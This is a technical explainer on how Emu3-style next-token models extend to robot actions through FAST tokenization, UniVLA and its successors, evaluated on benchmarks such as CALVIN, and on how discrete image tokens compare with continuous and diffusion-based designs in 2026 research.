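The 12B model scores far higher than Google's previous-generation model, which had an encoder and more than twice as many parameters. On InfoVQA, it scores about twice as high as Emu3. Part of the improvement comes from better language training and reasoning before answering, which the older models in this comparison did not do.

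Gemma 4 12B also uses far fewer tokens, about 455 patches for a 1024 × 1024 image compared with Emu3's 16,384 vision tokens. A patch can cover a much larger area than an Emu3 token because it can hold any combination of pixel values, while each token must be one of 32,768 options. However, Gemma can't produce images because it has no visual vocabulary from which to predict the next token.

Having no encoder still hurts its performance when the token budget is small. Ge's team notes that with 280 visual tokens per image, it is worse at converting documents to text than the E4B model, which has an encoder and fewer than half as many effective parameters.

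## Adding robot actions to the sequence

Emu3 can already take in a picture and an instruction, so controlling a robot only requires a way to output movements. Researchers turned movements into tokens and trained the model to predict them, producing a vision-language-action model. It receives camera images and an instruction such as "open the drawer" and outputs robot commands.

The robot models based on Emu3 use action tokens, but some other robot models do not. *MMaDA-VLA* (2026) distinguishes models that add action tokens to a language model's vocabulary from models that use an extra module to produce continuous commands. The robot model in *Qwen-VLA* (2026) is built on Alibaba's Qwen and has such a module, which works much like a diffusion model.

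### From movements to tokens

Controlling a typical robot arm takes seven numbers per time step: three for the gripper's position, three for its rotation and one to open or close it. The simplest tokenizer divides the range of each number into 256 bins and uses one token per number. A two-armed robot controlled at 50 steps per second therefore needs 700 tokens for one second of movement.

Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, found that models learn poorly from such tokens. A smooth movement hardly changes in a fiftieth of a second, so a model can get a low loss by repeating the previous value. They showed this by training a small transformer to draw a smooth curve through four points. The model did well with 25 values per curve, but as the number rose towards 800, the error grew until the model just copied the first value.

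Their tokenizer, FAST, compresses a short run of movements in four steps:

1. It rescales each of the seven numbers so that nearly all values lie between −1 and 1.
2. It applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG also uses, to each number's series of values. This describes the series as a sum of slow and fast waves.
3. It multiplies the size of each wave by 10 and rounds to a whole number.
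4. It lists the results, slowest waves first, and merges common combinations into single tokens, as text tokenizers merge letters into words.

For a series a₀, …, a_{H−1}, the size of wave k is

Cₖ = sₖ · Σₙ aₙ cos(πk(2n + 1) / 2H)

where s₀ is √(1/H) and every other sₖ is √(2/H). Suppose a gripper slows down as it approaches a handle, moving 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 units in four steps. The transform gives 1.00, 0.45, 0 and 0.03, which become 10, 4, 0 and 0. Reversing the procedure gives 0.76, 0.61, 0.39 and 0.24, close to the original movement. Real series are longer and produce many more zeros, which the last step packs into a few tokens.

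FAST needs 53 tokens instead of 700 for the two-armed robot. For single arms it needs 20 to 29 tokens per second, whether the arm receives 5 commands per second or 20. Since the slowest waves come first, the model predicts the overall shape of the movement before the details, which the team found made the robots' behaviour more stable.

Unlike Emu3's vision tokenizer, FAST contains no neural network. It learns only which combinations to merge, and this takes a few minutes. In Pertsch's tests, it did as well as a learned tokenizer, and better on some tasks that require dexterity. *FASTer* (2025) returned to a learned codebook and reports a better trade-off between accuracy and the number of tokens.

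### A robot's sequence

UniVLA is the first of the Emu3-based robot models. *Unified Vision-Language-Action Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a joint project of BAAI and three other Chinese institutions. Xinlong Wang, who led the work on Emu3, took part. An unrelated robot model from 2025 has the same name. UniVLA keeps Emu3's transformer and its tokenizers for text and images. The 1,024 FAST tokens replace the last 1,024 entries of the text vocabulary, so the model doesn't get any larger.

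A simplified sequence, with invented action tokens, looks like this:

```
open the drawer
[image starts]    scene camera: 625 tokens, wrist camera: 100 tokens   [image ends]
[actions start]   212  877  35  640 ...                                [actions end]
[image starts]    scene camera: 625 tokens, wrist camera: 100 tokens   [image ends]
[actions start]
```

The model continues from the last line with tokens that encode ten time steps of movement, and FAST converts these back into commands. The robot carries them out, the cameras take new pictures and the cycle repeats. The pictures are small, 200 × 200 pixels from the scene camera and 80 × 80 from the wrist, so the model can predict its next movement based on about 1,450 vision tokens. When the team trained the model to act, they computed the loss only on the action tokens.

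### The CALVIN test

*CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) simulates a desk with a robot arm, a drawer, a sliding door, a light switch, a button and three coloured blocks. The robot has to perform 34 tasks, such as turning on the light or lifting the red block. Software checks the result against fixed criteria, such as whether the drawer moved at least 10 cm.

The main test consists of 1,000 chains of five instructions. The robot receives the next instruction only if it has completed the current one, and the score is the average number completed, so the maximum is 5. The score also equals the sum of the shares of chains in which the robot completes at least one, two, three, four and five instructions. For UniVLA:

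0.985 + 0.961 + 0.931 + 0.899 + 0.851 = 4.63

If every instruction were equally difficult, finishing 85.1% of the chains would mean completing about 97% of individual instructions. The best model that Mees and colleagues tested in 2021 finished fewer than one chain in a thousand.

CALVIN has four versions of the desk, with different textures and with the door, drawer, button and switch in different places. UniVLA's score of 4.63 is for training on all four and testing on the fourth, where the best earlier model in the team's tables scored 4.49. In a harder test, the model trains on only the other three before being tested on the fourth. UniVLA scored 4.41 on this test, and the best earlier model in the tables scored 4.28.

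In the interview published by Geopolitechs, Huang describes a similar experiment in the *Nature* paper. BAAI converted Emu3 into a vision-language-action model, and he says it performed as well on CALVIN as models designed for robotics. He gives no score, and the model may differ from UniVLA, but UniVLA's results make his claim plausible. He also says that BAAI encoded vision, language and action directly as tokens, while some other approaches need extra stages of video training. UniVLA did have such a stage, and the team measured how much it contributed.

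### Learning from video before learning to act

Before UniVLA learned any actions, the team trained it to predict what a camera would see next. Each training sequence was an instruction followed by six frames, about one second apart. The loss covered only the vision tokens. The task is much like the video continuation Emu3 can already do, but with far fewer frames per second. A model that predicts how a scene will change is often called a world model. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) notes that UniVLA acquires this ability without a separate world model.

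The videos don't need any record of the robot's commands, so the team could include about 220,000 clips of people handling everyday objects, along with recordings of many different robots. Video also provides far more to learn from, since each 256 × 256-pixel frame adds 1,024 tokens to predict, while a second of one arm's movement adds about 30.

To find out what made the difference, the team tried several kinds of preliminary training on the same robot data, without the clips of people. They then trained every version on actions in the same way:

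| Preliminary training | CALVIN (out of 5) | LIBERO | SimplerEnv |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.46 | 48.5% | 0.0% |
| Predict actions | 0.52 | 43.9% | 0.0% |
| Predict an image from the instruction | 3.79 | 69.8% | 6.3% |
| Predict video without an instruction | 3.59 | 78.9% | 17.7% |
| Predict video from an instruction | 4.61 | 94.2% | 64.6% |

On LIBERO and SimplerEnv, two other sets of simulated tasks, preliminary training on actions made the results worse. The team attributes this to differences in how the datasets represent actions. What the model learns from pictures transfers more easily, because a drawer slides open in much the same way whichever robot pulls it.

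These results seem to contradict Huang, but another experiment partly supports him. The team skipped the video stage and kept a loss on the vision tokens during action training, weighted half as much as the loss on the action tokens. The model scored 4.42 on CALVIN and 88.7% on LIBERO. So a model needs to learn to predict images to score close to the best earlier robot models, but it doesn't need a separate video stage to do so. The video stage still added 0.19 on CALVIN and 5.5 percentage points on LIBERO.

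UniVLA may have needed the extra stage more than the *Nature* model did, because it started from the weights of Emu3's first pretraining stage, which included no video. A model that started from the second stage would already have learned something about motion.

The benefit may also be smaller for a robot in an unfamiliar place. The videos included 22,966 clips from CALVIN and 3,386 from LIBERO, so the model had trained on video of the simulated desks before it learned to act at them. If the clips included the fourth desk, that desk wasn't entirely new in the harder test either. The same caution applies to UniVLA's result with a tenth of CALVIN's action data. It scored 0.15 without the video stage and 3.19 with it, but that stage had already trained the model on many recordings without actions.

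### Generating the next image along with the action

UniVLA predicts future images only during training. When it controls a robot, it generates the actions directly. *Unified Diffusion VLA* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead generates a future image at the same time as the actions that should bring it about.

They started from Emu3 and used the same kinds of tokens, but replaced token-by-token generation with discrete diffusion, somewhat as BAAI did for images in Emu3.5. The future image and the actions both start as blanks, and in each pass the model fills in the tokens it predicts with the most confidence, until none are blank. Action tokens can use information from the unfinished image, but image tokens can't use information from the actions. The image thus works as a goal, and the model has to find movements that lead to it.

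This model scored 4.64 on CALVIN, compared with 4.26 for UniVLA, when both were given only the current camera images. UniVLA does better with past frames, and scored 4.63 with one earlier observation in its context. The remaining difference of 0.01 is meaningless, since Chen's team tested 500 chains and chance alone would typically shift such an average by about 0.04. Their tables for LIBERO and SimplerEnv leave out UniVLA, whose published scores are higher, at 95.5% against 92.7% on LIBERO and 69.8% against 62.5% on SimplerEnv.

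The experiments within the paper are better evidence for the method:

| What the model generates, and how | CALVIN |
|---|---|
| Actions only | 4.21 |
| Current image and actions, denoised together | 4.39 |
| Future image and actions, one token at a time | 4.18 |
| Future image and actions, denoised separately | 4.35 |
| Future image and actions, denoised together | 4.64 |

Generating a future image token by token didn't help the robot, and it ran at only 50 tokens per second, compared with 219 for joint denoising. Next-token prediction works well for UniVLA's short runs of actions, but it seems a poor way to produce a whole image before every movement.

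### Predicting what other cameras would see

A robot often can't see what it needs to, for example when a pot hides a switch. In *UniviewVLA*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained UniVLA's Emu3-based transformer to predict how the next moment will look from viewpoints where the robot has no camera. For the simulated tasks, they made the training images by replaying recorded movements with extra virtual cameras.

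One full view takes 625 tokens, which the model needed 6 to 7 seconds to generate. The team therefore trained it to predict only the 16 tokens that change most between one moment and the next, which takes 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. The model tries several viewpoints and measures how uncertain its action predictions are with each, using the entropy

H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the probabilities of all possible next tokens. It keeps the viewpoint with the lowest average entropy and chooses again after 30 steps.

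On CALVIN, where little is hidden, UniviewVLA scored 4.60, slightly below UniVLA's 4.63. But on six simulated tasks with hidden objects, it succeeded in 73.3% of attempts with the usual two cameras, compared with 40.0% for a comparable model with the same two cameras and 66.3% for one with a third camera. The predicted views help because the model has seen similar scenes from other angles and can use the instruction and the visible parts to predict the rest, though they can't reveal an object that the robot has no information about.

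### From the simulator to a real robot

Mees and colleagues deliberately kept CALVIN simple. The blocks are single-coloured basic shapes, and the desk, robot and scene camera are always in the same position. Even the unfamiliar desk has the same kinds of objects as the others. A high score therefore doesn't show that a robot could find a mug in a cluttered kitchen or handle something soft.

A simulator can also pause while the model computes. Pertsch and colleagues measured about 750 milliseconds to generate one second of movement with FAST tokens, compared with 100 milliseconds for a diffusion version of the same robot model. The delay caused no problems in their tests, where the robots handled stationary objects, but it would matter for catching a cup as it tips over. Their model used 2 billion parameters to generate tokens, while UniVLA has 8.5 billion.

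The evidence from real robots is thin. Wang and colleagues recorded about 4,200 demonstrations of eight tasks, such as folding clothes and inserting a plug, on a two-armed robot. They say that video training brought "substantial benefits" there too, but publish no success rates. Chen and colleagues report that their model succeeded more than 80% of the time at stacking bowls, putting blocks in a box and folding towels, and did better than UniVLA. They tested each method 30 times, and 24 successes in 30 attempts would be compatible with a true success rate from about 63% to 90%.

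Xu's team tested two real tasks with hidden objects, 15 times each:

| Setup | Oreo onto a hidden plate | Moving a partly hidden doll |
|---|---|---|
| Two cameras | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 |
| Three cameras | 6 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| UniviewVLA, two cameras | 8 of 15 | 7 of 15 |

After training on 100 demonstrations of each task, UniviewVLA did about as well as a model with a third camera, but it still failed in half of its attempts. On LIBERO's simulated tasks, where the important objects are in view, the same method succeeded 95.8% of the time.

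## Choosing between discrete tokens and continuous representations

Emu3 can treat words, pictures and robot movements alike because its developers turned all of them into entries in one vocabulary. That is no longer the only way to build a single model for text and images. By late 2026, developers had three main designs to choose from:

| | Discrete tokens (Emu3) | Mixed design | Continuous vectors in sequence |
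|---|---|---|---|
| Loss for text | cross-entropy | cross-entropy | cross-entropy |
| Loss for images | cross-entropy | denoising error for the whole image | denoising error for one vector at a time |
| Attention within an image | earlier tokens only | both directions | usually earlier vectors only |
| Transformer passes per image | one per token | one per denoising step | one per vector |

### One loss and one set of tools

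With discrete tokens, a model can process pictures the same way it processes text, using one output table and one loss. Engineers can also train and run it with software written for language models. BAAI used one such program, vLLM, to make Emu3.5 four to five times faster. UniVLA added robot actions just by reassigning 1,024 entries of the text vocabulary.

Training with cross-entropy also lets the model compute an exact probability for a finished picture, so BAAI could apply the direct preference optimization formula to Emu3's pictures unchanged. Diffusion models don't provide this probability directly, so their developers have to approximate it.

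Huang Tiejun, BAAI's chairman, is drawn mainly to this generality because of his view of general intelligence. A developer can accept the practical argument without sharing that view. But the tools don't transfer completely. Emu3's code has to force row breaks into place and run two branches for guidance, and the fast version of Emu3.5 needed a new scheduler. The design also loses detail in quantization and takes thousands of steps to generate each picture.

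### Removing noise inside a language model

*Transfusion* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by researchers at Meta, described the mixed design a month before BAAI released the Emu3 preprint. Its model compresses a 256 × 256 image into a 32 × 32 grid of vectors with eight numbers each. The compression network, a variational autoencoder (VAE), resembles Emu3's tokenizer without the codebook. The transformer takes the vectors in groups of four, so an image fills 256 positions in the sequence.

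A continuous vector has no list of possible values, so the model can't give each value a probability as it does for words. Instead, the training software adds random noise ε to the image, and the model learns to estimate that noise. The total loss is

L = L_text + λ · ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

L_text is the usual cross-entropy, x_t is the noisy image, t is the amount of noise, c is the preceding context and ε_θ is the model's estimate. Zhou's team set λ, the weight of the image loss, to 5.

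To generate an illustrated answer, the model writes text until it produces a marker for the start of an image. The software then adds 256 positions of pure noise. In each of 250 steps, the transformer processes all these positions together and removes a little noise, overwriting the previous version. After that, the software adds an end marker and the model goes back to writing text.

Many later models use flow matching, a related method with a simpler path from noise to image. Tong and colleagues mix the clean vector z₀ with noise in proportion to t, which runs from 0 to 1:

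z_t = (1 − t) · ε + t · z₀

The model learns to predict the direction z₀ − ε. If one number in the clean vector is 0.8 and its noise is −0.4, then at t = 0.25 the mixture is −0.1 and the correct direction is 1.2. Following that direction for the remaining 0.75 of the path adds 0.9, which gives the clean value of 0.8. The model's estimates are less exact, so Tong's team divides the path into 25 steps.

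The mixed design avoids quantization, and the number of passes doesn't have to grow with image size. It shares nearly all its parameters between text and images, and it still handles text like an ordinary language model. But it requires a second output layer, a special attention pattern and software that switches between two ways of generating. The image also changes on every denoising pass, so its keys and values can't be stored for reuse until it is finished.

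Training on noisy images also makes it harder for a model to learn captioning. When an image came before its caption, Zhou's model had to predict the caption from a noisy image. Limiting the noise in those cases to half the usual range raised the captioning score from 25.4 to 29.4 for a 0.76-billion-parameter model, and from 33.7 to 35.2 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Predicting continuous vectors in order

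A developer can also keep Emu3's order of generation and drop only the codebook. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RAE-AR*, describe how this works. The transformer reads the image vectors so far and outputs a vector z that summarises what should come next. A small second network starts from noise and, guided by z, produces the next image vector. It has its own denoising loss:

L = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t | t, z)‖²

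Predicting the next vector directly with a squared error would blur the picture, as it does in a tokenizer. The small network instead starts from random noise, which lets it produce one plausible continuation.

This approach is appealing because the transformer keeps the forward-only attention and stored keys and values of a language model, without losing information to a codebook. But it still has to run once for every vector. *BitDance* (Ai, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports times for several generators on an Nvidia H100 processor. NextStep-1, a 14-billion-parameter model of this kind, took 402 seconds to generate a 1024 × 1024 picture, while three models that denoise whole images took between 20 and 23 seconds.

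### Tokens against denoising in a controlled test

Zhou's team compared the mixed design with discrete tokens at five model sizes, up to 7 billion parameters. The largest models trained on 500 billion tokens, half of them text. The token models followed the recipe of Meta's Chameleon. The image-compression networks for both designs had the same architecture and trained on the same data for the same time, but Chameleon's version added a codebook of 16,384 entries.

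| Measure, at 7 billion parameters | Mixed design | Discrete tokens | Computation the mixed design needed to match the tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID of generated images (lower is better) | 16.8 | 29.6 | 3% |
| Match between image and prompt (CLIP score) | 25.5 | 24.3 | 32% |
| Captioning score (CIDEr) | 27.2 | 18.0 | 22% |
| Perplexity on web text (lower is better) | 7.72 | 8.41 | 49% |
| Average accuracy on text tests | 61.5% | 59.1% | 60% |

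The mixed design matched the token model's FID with 1/34 of the computation. It needed about a third of the computation to match the token model on how well images fit the prompt, which matters more to most users.

This is strong evidence against Chameleon's recipe, but quantization wasn't the only difference. In the mixed models, all parts of an image could exchange information. Removing this from a 0.76-billion-parameter model with a simple input layer raised its FID from 20.3 to 61.3. The token models also used 1,024 tokens for an image that filled 256 positions in the mixed models. Since both trained on the same total number of positions, the mixed models presumably saw about four times as many images.

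The text results are more surprising, because both designs handle text the same way. At 0.76 billion parameters, a text-only model had a perplexity of 10.1, and adding image denoising raised it to 10.4. Chameleon's architecture changes, made to keep training stable, raised the text-only model's perplexity to 11.0, and predicting image tokens then raised it to 11.8. The researchers suggest that text and image tokens compete for probability because they share an output vocabulary. Emu3 also has a shared vocabulary, so that part of the penalty may apply to it too. The part caused by the architecture changes may not, because Emu3 stays closer to Llama 2's design.

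Zhou's team then trained a 7.3-billion-parameter mixed model on 2 trillion tokens. It scored 0.63 on GenEval, compared with 0.54 for Emu3 with the original prompts, and matched Llama 1's average of 66.1% on the text tests. But it made only 256 × 256 images, and the team didn't train it on video.

### Giving tokens more bits

Discrete tokens may have looked worse than they are because developers compressed images too heavily. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Autoregressive Image Generation with Masked Bit Modeling* by counting bits. A grid of h × w tokens from a codebook with C entries holds h · w · log₂C bits. An h × w grid of continuous vectors with D numbers each holds h · w · 16D bits at the usual 16-bit precision.

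Stable Diffusion's standard VAE uses 65,536 bits for a 256 × 256 image. A typical 16 × 16 grid of tokens with a codebook of 16,384 entries uses 3,584 bits, about 18 times fewer. When Yu's team gave their discrete tokenizer 65,536 bits, its reconstructions had an rFID of 0.33, better than the VAE's 0.62. With 16,384 bits, its rFID was 0.50.

Emu3 already used more bits per image than most token models. It encodes the same image in 15,360 bits, with a 15-bit token for each 8 × 8 region, but its sequence is four times as long as a 16 × 16 grid would produce. Emu3.5 uses only 4,352 bits. By this measure, the criticism applies more to Emu3.5 than to Emu3, which may help explain why BAAI added an optional diffusion decoder to recover detail.

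More bits per token are useful only if the transformer can predict them. A normal output table needs a row for every codebook entry, so it takes too much memory somewhere above 18 bits per token. Predicting each bit separately saves memory but doesn't capture how the bits depend on each other. If the only plausible tokens are 00 and 11, equally likely, independent predictions produce 01 or 10 half the time.

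The team's solution, called BAR, gives the transformer a small extra network that starts with all the bits of a token hidden. It reveals a few at a time, and each new group depends on those already revealed. They tested it on ImageNet pictures, where the model receives a category instead of a written prompt:

| Bits per token | rFID of reconstructions | FID with a normal output table | FID with BAR |
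|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 1.73 | 1.48 |
| 14 | 1.06 | 1.52 | 1.22 |
| 16 | 1.02 | 1.63 | 1.19 |
| 18 | 0.93 | 1.91 | 1.20 |
| 32 | 0.70 | out of memory | 1.37 |
| 64 | 0.50 | out of memory | 1.67 |

Reconstructions kept improving with more bits per token, but generated pictures didn't. With a normal output table like Emu3's, the best result came at 14 bits, close to the 15 BAAI chose for Emu3. BAR did best at 16 bits, and a larger version reached an FID of 0.99, ahead of the best diffusion model in the comparison at 1.13. So discrete tokens can compete with diffusion on this test, but that result didn't come from using a huge codebook.

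### Small errors in long sequences

Ai's team, from ByteDance and several universities, gives a different reason to keep tokens discrete. Suppose a number in an image vector should be 1 and the model produces 0.93. In a continuous sequence, 0.93 stays in the context and may make every later prediction slightly less accurate. If the only allowed values are −1 and 1, the software rounds 0.93 to 1 and the error disappears. Rounding helps only when the value has the right sign, and otherwise makes the error larger.

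BitDance applies this idea to tokens made of 32 to 256 binary values. It tests the idea by training the same kind of sequential generator on its binary tokens and on the vectors of two existing VAEs. The binary tokens gave an FID of 1.79, and the VAEs gave 3.16 and 4.84.

Discreteness wasn't the only difference between the tokenizers, and another result in the paper suggests that it isn't essential. SphereAR uses continuous vectors but forces them all to the same length. With 943 million parameters, it has an FID of 1.34, compared with 1.24 for a BitDance model of similar size. The drift therefore seems to come mostly from vectors that can take any value. *RAE-AR* reduced the drift by adding noise to the earlier vectors during training, so that the model learned to handle imperfect ones.

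BitDance also generates neighbouring tokens together. Its 14-billion-parameter version, built on a Qwen3 language model, produces 16 tokens at a time. After training on fewer than 450 million image-text pairs, it scored 0.86 on GenEval and 88.28 on DPG-Bench, almost the same as Emu3.5's scores. A short extra round of training raised the number of tokens to 64 and barely changed the scores. This faster version makes a 1024 × 1024 picture in 12.4 seconds, less time than the diffusion models in the same test.

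These results support discrete tokens more than they support Emu3's method. BitDance generates its binary tokens with a diffusion loss. BAR keeps cross-entropy but uses it to predict hidden bits, which it reveals over several passes that its developers compare to denoising. Both use discrete image tokens, but neither has a language model's output layer. A developer who adopts either one loses part of the shared toolchain that made tokens attractive.

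### Semantic features or compressed pixels

Developers of continuous designs can take the vectors from a VAE, which learned to reproduce pixels, or from a vision encoder such as SigLIP 2, which learned what pictures show. Tong's team compared the two options by training mixed models from scratch, so that an existing language model couldn't influence the result. They used a separately trained decoder to turn SigLIP 2's features back into pictures. Together, the encoder and decoder are called a representation autoencoder.

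SigLIP 2 beat the VAEs at both generating images and answering questions about them. In one series of tests, it raised the DPG-Bench score from 0.47 to 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 1 and slightly improved the model's predictions of text. SigLIP 2 alone also worked better than using SigLIP 2 for understanding and a VAE for generation, as several earlier models did.

The *RAE-AR* experiments gave nearly the opposite result. When a model predicted the vectors one at a time, a standard VAE gave an FID of 3.2 and SigLIP 2 gave 34.1. Each SigLIP 2 vector had 768 numbers, which the small denoising network modeled poorly, and every mistake became part of the context for later predictions. Rescaling the vectors and adding noise during training brought semantic features close to the VAE's level. The best representation therefore depends on how the model generates it, and semantic features suit a design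 that denoises the whole image at once.

Representations that avoid quantization can also lose detail. Tong's team trained decoders on features from different layers of SigLIP 2. Reconstructions from the first layer had a PSNR of 29.6, while those from the last layer, which the team's models use, had a PSNR of 20.9, a typical pixel error of about 23 out of 255. Emu3's tokenizer had errors of 16 to 21 in BAAI's video test. The test images differ, but a continuous model built on semantic features may well lose as much fine detail as Emu3 does.

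The same study suggests that images don't have to make a model worse at language. Training on text and silent video gave slightly better text predictions than training on the same amount of text alone. Captioned images made them slightly worse, which the researchers attribute to the difference in style between captions and ordinary web text. But Khandelwal's team found that images clearly interfered with learning text when the model predicted Emu3.5's tokens. That fits the penalty Zhou's team measured, though the studies used different data and architectures.

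Replacing the feed-forward networks with many small experts helped further. The model routed each token to 16 experts, and increasing the total from 32 to about 1,000 improved results on both text and images without more computation per token. The experts had no preassigned jobs, but most came to specialise in text. The model used largely the same experts to generate images as to understand them.

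With experts, the ideal ratio of visual to text data also grew more slowly as models got larger. The study's exponents imply that making a model ten times as large multiplies the ratio by about 2.2 with experts and 3.7 without them.

### The comparison nobody has run

None of these studies compares models trained on Emu3's data with and without Emu3's tokens. Zhou's team tested Chameleon's recipe, with half as many codebook entries as Emu3 and images a quarter as large in area as Emu3's. Tong's team compared only continuous representations. The decisive experiments on BAR and BitDance used small ImageNet images from fixed categories, and the BitDance paper relies only on published scores for Emu3.

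Video is the largest gap in the evidence, because the tests of image losses all used still images. Drift might matter more over the 120,000 tokens of an Emu3 clip than over 256 tokens, which would favour discrete tokens. But the number of steps might matter more than drift, as BAAI's change of method for Emu3.5 suggests. A useful test would be to train two Emu3-sized models on the same captioned clips, one with discrete tokens and one with continuous representations, using the same number of bits per frame and the same total computation.

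### What developers built in 2026

Three models from the second half of 2026 generate images by denoising continuous vectors. The American company Reka released a preview of a 19-billion-parameter model in October. Reka's *Rho-1* (2026) describes one output layer that predicts the next text token and another that removes noise from images and video. The model processes its input and the material it is generating in separate streams that share attention. A faster version needs only eight denoising passes.

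Reka's motive is similar to BAAI's. Reka argues that chaining specialised models adds delay at every handoff and gives each model only a narrow request. In its demonstration, Rho-1 draws a lighthouse, puts a box around it, animates the scene, changes the weather to snow and then describes what changed, all in one conversation. Reka trained Rho-1 from scratch, so it was free to choose the loss. It shared Emu3's goal of a single network but used a different loss for images.

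*MODUS* (Ye, An and colleagues, 2026) extended the mixed design to 15 kinds of data. Captions, object boxes and compact image features become discrete tokens, which the model predicts one at a time. Photographs, depth maps and five other kinds of picture stay continuous, and the model produces them by flow matching. The team started from BAGEL, an existing mixed model, and MODUS kept most of its ability, scoring 0.81 on GenEval and 51.1 on MMMU, compared with 0.86 and 53.2 for BAGEL.

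Their experiments also show why a developer might keep pixel-based (VAE) features alongside semantic ones. When the model estimated which way each surface in a room was facing, it was off by 35.3 degrees on average with semantic features alone, 20.0 with VAE features alone and 19.9 with both. Denoising also caused a new problem. Because every kind of picture starts from the same noise, a model trained with a common schedule sometimes produced a photograph when asked for a depth map. Training more often on very noisy examples reduced these errors.

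The third model, Multimodal Flow, predicts continuous representations even for words. 机器之心's *不做Token化，也不搞双系统！多模态模型有了第三条路* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes the method, which was developed by researchers at Huazhong University of Science and Technology and Horizon Robotics. A frozen text encoder turns each group of eight text tokens into continuous vectors, and SigLIP 2 does the same for each image. The model is trained on both with a single flow-matching loss. It generates one block at a time, and each block can draw on all earlier ones.

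This gives Multimodal Flow a single loss, as in Emu3, but the loss comes from diffusion research instead of language modelling. The main model, MF-1, has 1.6 billion parameters and was trained on 150 billion tokens. It scored 0.821 on GenEval. On MMBench, it scored 67.2, compared with 58.5 for Emu3's chat model. In a comparison with equal data and parameters, it beat a Transfusion-type model and a Chameleon-type model on image generation and visual question answering.

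MF-1 depends on two pretrained encoders, a kind of component Emu3 was meant to do without. Its reported scores cover images and questions about them, so they don't show whether a larger version could write or reason as well as a language model. That matters because giving up next-token prediction for text means abandoning the method used by the leading chatbots.

These three models are too few to represent the whole field. Some newer models still use discrete image tokens, including ByteDance's BitDance and Apertus 1.5, which adopted Emu3.5's tokenizer. But most of the new designs replace cross-entropy over a list of image tokens with some form of denoising.

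### BAAI moves on to physical states

BAAI changed direction as well. In June 2026 its director, Wang Zhongyuan, told journalists that the next kind of model should predict the next physical state instead of the next token (董, 2026, *对话智源王仲远*). By a state he means what is happening in a scene and what an action would do to it, not only how the scene looks. For example, the model should represent whether a falling bottle has its cap on.

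Wang argues that a video generator isn't yet a world model, because it can produce flying pigs as easily as a real scene. He wants a model whose predictions obey physics, connect actions to their consequences and stay consistent over time. In one of his examples, the camera leaves a clock and later returns to it. A generator that only produces plausible frames may show any time, whereas a world model should advance the clock by the time the camera was away.

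BAAI presented two early systems. Physis-v0.1 is meant as a general base for industry, robotics and scientific simulation. RoboBrain Orca applies the same idea to robots in places such as warehouses and hotels. Wang showed first results from Physis, including the clock and realistic refraction of light. He said the model was at a very early stage and compared the field to deep learning in 2012.

He describes the approach as combining language-centred models with models that predict visual features. Both would share one internal space, from which the model could produce different kinds of output. This leaves the choice of loss open, since the space could consist of discrete tokens or continuous vectors. The approach differs from Emu3, whose tokens had to preserve enough detail to reconstruct the pixels.

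Wang said that the new models continue and extend the work on the Emu models, which combined text, images and video but not sound or action, and had no strong physical constraints. Some members of the Emu team now work on the new models. BAAI considers its multimodal approach proven and is leaving further development to industry.

His account is fair about the goal. Emu3 was already an attempt to learn about the world by predicting what comes next in many kinds of data, and UniVLA showed that this helped robots. His account is less fair about the recipe, because the preprint's title, "next-token prediction is all you need", excludes any other target of prediction.

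Tong's experiments give some support to the new goal but don't settle the method. Their mixed model received four views from a moving robot and a movement command in ordinary text, and predicted the next view. Planning with these predictions worked nearly as well with 1% navigation data in training as with much more, so most of the ability came from general video, images and text. Wang expects collecting enough data about physical interaction to take another three to five years.
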